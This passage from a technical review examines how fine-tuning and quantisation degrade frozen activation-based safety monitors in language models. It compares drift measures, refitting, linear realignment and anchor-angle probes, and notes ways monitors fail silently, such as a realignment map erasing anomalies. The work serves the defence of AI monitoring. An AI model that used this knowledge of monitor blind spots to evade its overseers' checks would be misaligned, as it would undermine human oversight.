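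The test models appear to be the paper's small synthetic ones, with eight layers and 256-coordinate hidden states, trained on template-based stories. For a model that small, 1,500 steps may be a large share of its training, so the speed of the decay is a poor guide to how quickly light fine-tuning would affect a finished model with billions of parameters.

Sometimes the information itself disappears. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia 160M with extra classifiers that made one layer encode whether certain words had appeared in the recent text. Newly fitted probes could then detect these words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of ordinary training without the extra classifiers, new probes reached 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps, 0.79 to 0.81. A comparison model that never had the extra classifiers scored 0.77 to 0.80. Realigning an old probe can't repair this loss,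 because even a new linear probe can't read the information well.

### Measures that ignore rotation

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes detecting such changes without labels by checking how stable the geometry is. The measure splits the coordinates of the hidden states into two random halves and computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs within each half. It then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances and averages it over 30 splits. A high value means that the pattern of distances is much the same in both halves. Rotating the states can change this value, because it changes which information is in which half.

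The score that Raju uses to compare two versions of a model is a different one:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \rho_s\left(D_{\text{old}},\, D_{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the list of cosine distances computed from all the coordinates, and $\rho_s$ is the rank correlation. A rotation leaves these distances unchanged, so the drift after a quarter turn is zero, even if a frozen probe now misclassifies every input. CKA and Procrustes distance, the two standard measures in the comparison, are also unchanged by rotation.

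Raju measured this drift in 23 pairs of models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The average was 25.1% with the new score and 12.9% with CKA. The two percentages are on different scales, so the higher one isn't necessarily evidence of greater sensitivity, which is how Raju interprets it. In a test on small LoRA-style changes, the AUROC for detecting them was 0.990 with the new score, 0.988 with Procrustes distance and 0.987 with CKA.

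A low drift score shouldn't reassure someone using a frozen monitor. Two Pythia models from separate training runs, one on deduplicated text, have a drift of 10.6%, the second lowest of all 23 pairs. Yet in Dingeto's experiment, no probe trained on one model worked without adjustment on a separately trained model.

Raju's main text gives average drifts from quantisation of 0.7% at 8 bits and 3.6% at 4 bits, while the appendix gives 2.1% and 6.2%. Both sets are far below the average for instruction tuning, which is consistent with Duan's finding that quantisation does much less damage.

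An operator can test a frozen monitor more directly by running stored safe prompts through the updated model and counting the alarms. This test needs no unsafe examples and detects a rotation that produces false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the monitor still detects harmful content.

### Refitting the monitor

The simplest repair is to refit the monitor on states from the updated model. For a supervised probe that classifies prompts, the old labelled examples are enough, since an update doesn't change whether a prompt is harmful.

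A monitor fitted to safe data can be refitted after a model update without unsafe examples, which is an advantage. The operator runs the safe reference set through the updated model, fits the region again and resets the threshold. But if the monitor reads the model's responses, someone has to check that the new responses are still safe. If fine-tuning has made the model comply with requests it used to refuse, refitting on unchecked responses would make the monitor classify that compliance as normal.

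The best settings may also change with the model, as they did in Chen and colleagues' tests, and safe data alone wouldn't show this.

### Mapping new states back

Realignment leaves the monitor as it is and translates the new states into the old coordinates. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and chooses the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left\lVert h_i^{\text{old}} - \left(A\,h_i^{\text{new}} + b\right) \right\rVert^2$$

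Duan tested realignment without labels on 216 cases. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111 by Duan's criterion, which requires recovering only half of the lost AUROC. Typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and probes for harmful requests returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan randomly paired old and new states from different prompts, realignment made the probes much worse.

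Realignment could be riskier for an anomaly score because it can erase the anomaly. Suppose the harmless prompts used to fit the map all produce states with a third coordinate of 0. These prompts don't determine where the map sends a state with a third coordinate of 1. Of the maps that fit equally well, the one with the smallest weights moves that state onto the flat surface where the harmless states lie. A score that measures distance from the surface would then fall from 1 to 0.

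Restricting the map to rotations would avoid this, because a rotation keeps the state at the same distance from the surface. But rotations recovered only half the accuracy in Dingeto's test, so the operator might have to choose between a map that corrects normal states well and one that reliably preserves unusual ones. Including more varied prompts would reduce the problem, though unknown kinds of harm could still lie in directions the prompts don't cover.

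### Describing states by their angles to anchors

A monitor can avoid fixed coordinates altogether. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe a hidden state by its angles to the states of a fixed list of example texts, called anchors. For anchor $a_j$, the new coordinate is

$$r_j(x) = \arccos \frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_j)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_j)\rVert}$$

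With 300 anchors, each state becomes a list of its 300 angles to the anchors, however many dimensions the model's hidden states have. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model and keeps the same probe. In the two-coordinate example, if the safe state is the anchor, the unsafe state is 90 degrees from it both before and after the quarter turn.

In their main version, Bakker and Louizos first join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, so a probe can move between models with different numbers of layers without anyone choosing which layers match. They mostly tested the method on the harder problem of moving a probe to a completely different model. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsafe responses in two datasets and for predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. They chose the probe for the last column by testing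 each candidate on other models for which they had labels, and used no labels from the new model.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the hidden states of both models have 4,096 coordinates. The angles therefore preserve something between the two models that the raw coordinates don't.

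The method can also fail, and an operator without labels from the new model wouldn't notice. On gpt-oss 20B, a transferred probe predicted correct mathematics solutions with an AUROC of only 0.524, while probes trained directly on that model reached about 0.785. For BeaverTails, the AUROC was 0.630 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.575 on gpt-oss, though these estimates are very uncertain because the models gave few unsafe responses.

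Bakker and Louizos also tested updates to the same model, following Duan's setup. They trained safety probes on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, then quantised the models or fine-tuned them on refusals. The anchor probes that used all layers held up better than both ordinary probes and anchor probes that read one layer, so some of the gain may come from combining layers. The test used the same prompt collection as Duan's refusal-compliance task, the least affected of the four tasks. A test on personal information would be more demanding.

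A designer could fit an anomaly score to the lists of angles. But the angles don't depend on the length of a hidden state, so they could lose some of the differences in feature strength that distinguished unsafe states in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Why anomaly scores need their own test

Duan, Dingeto, Sahoo and colleagues, and Bakker and Louizos tested supervised classifiers, and Raju compared whole sets of states. None of them tested whether an anomaly score fitted to safe data still works after an update. Their results may not carry over to anomaly scores, because a linear probe depends on one direction, while an anomaly score can add up small changes in thousands of directions.

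Suppose quantisation adds a little noise to hidden states and raises their variance by 5% in every direction. A linear probe's AUROC would fall only slightly, from 0.950 to about 0.946. A monitor that flags states by their Mahalanobis distance could do much worse. If safe states are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, their average squared distance would rise from 4,096 to about 4,301, which is above the old threshold of about 4,245 for 5% false alarms. The monitor would then flag about 72% of safe states. In 20 dimensions, the same change would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 7%.

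A monitor that keeps only a few directions could therefore tolerate small updates much better, if the updates don't rotate those directions away. In either case, the operator could bring false alarms back to 5% by resetting the threshold on safe prompts run through the updated model.
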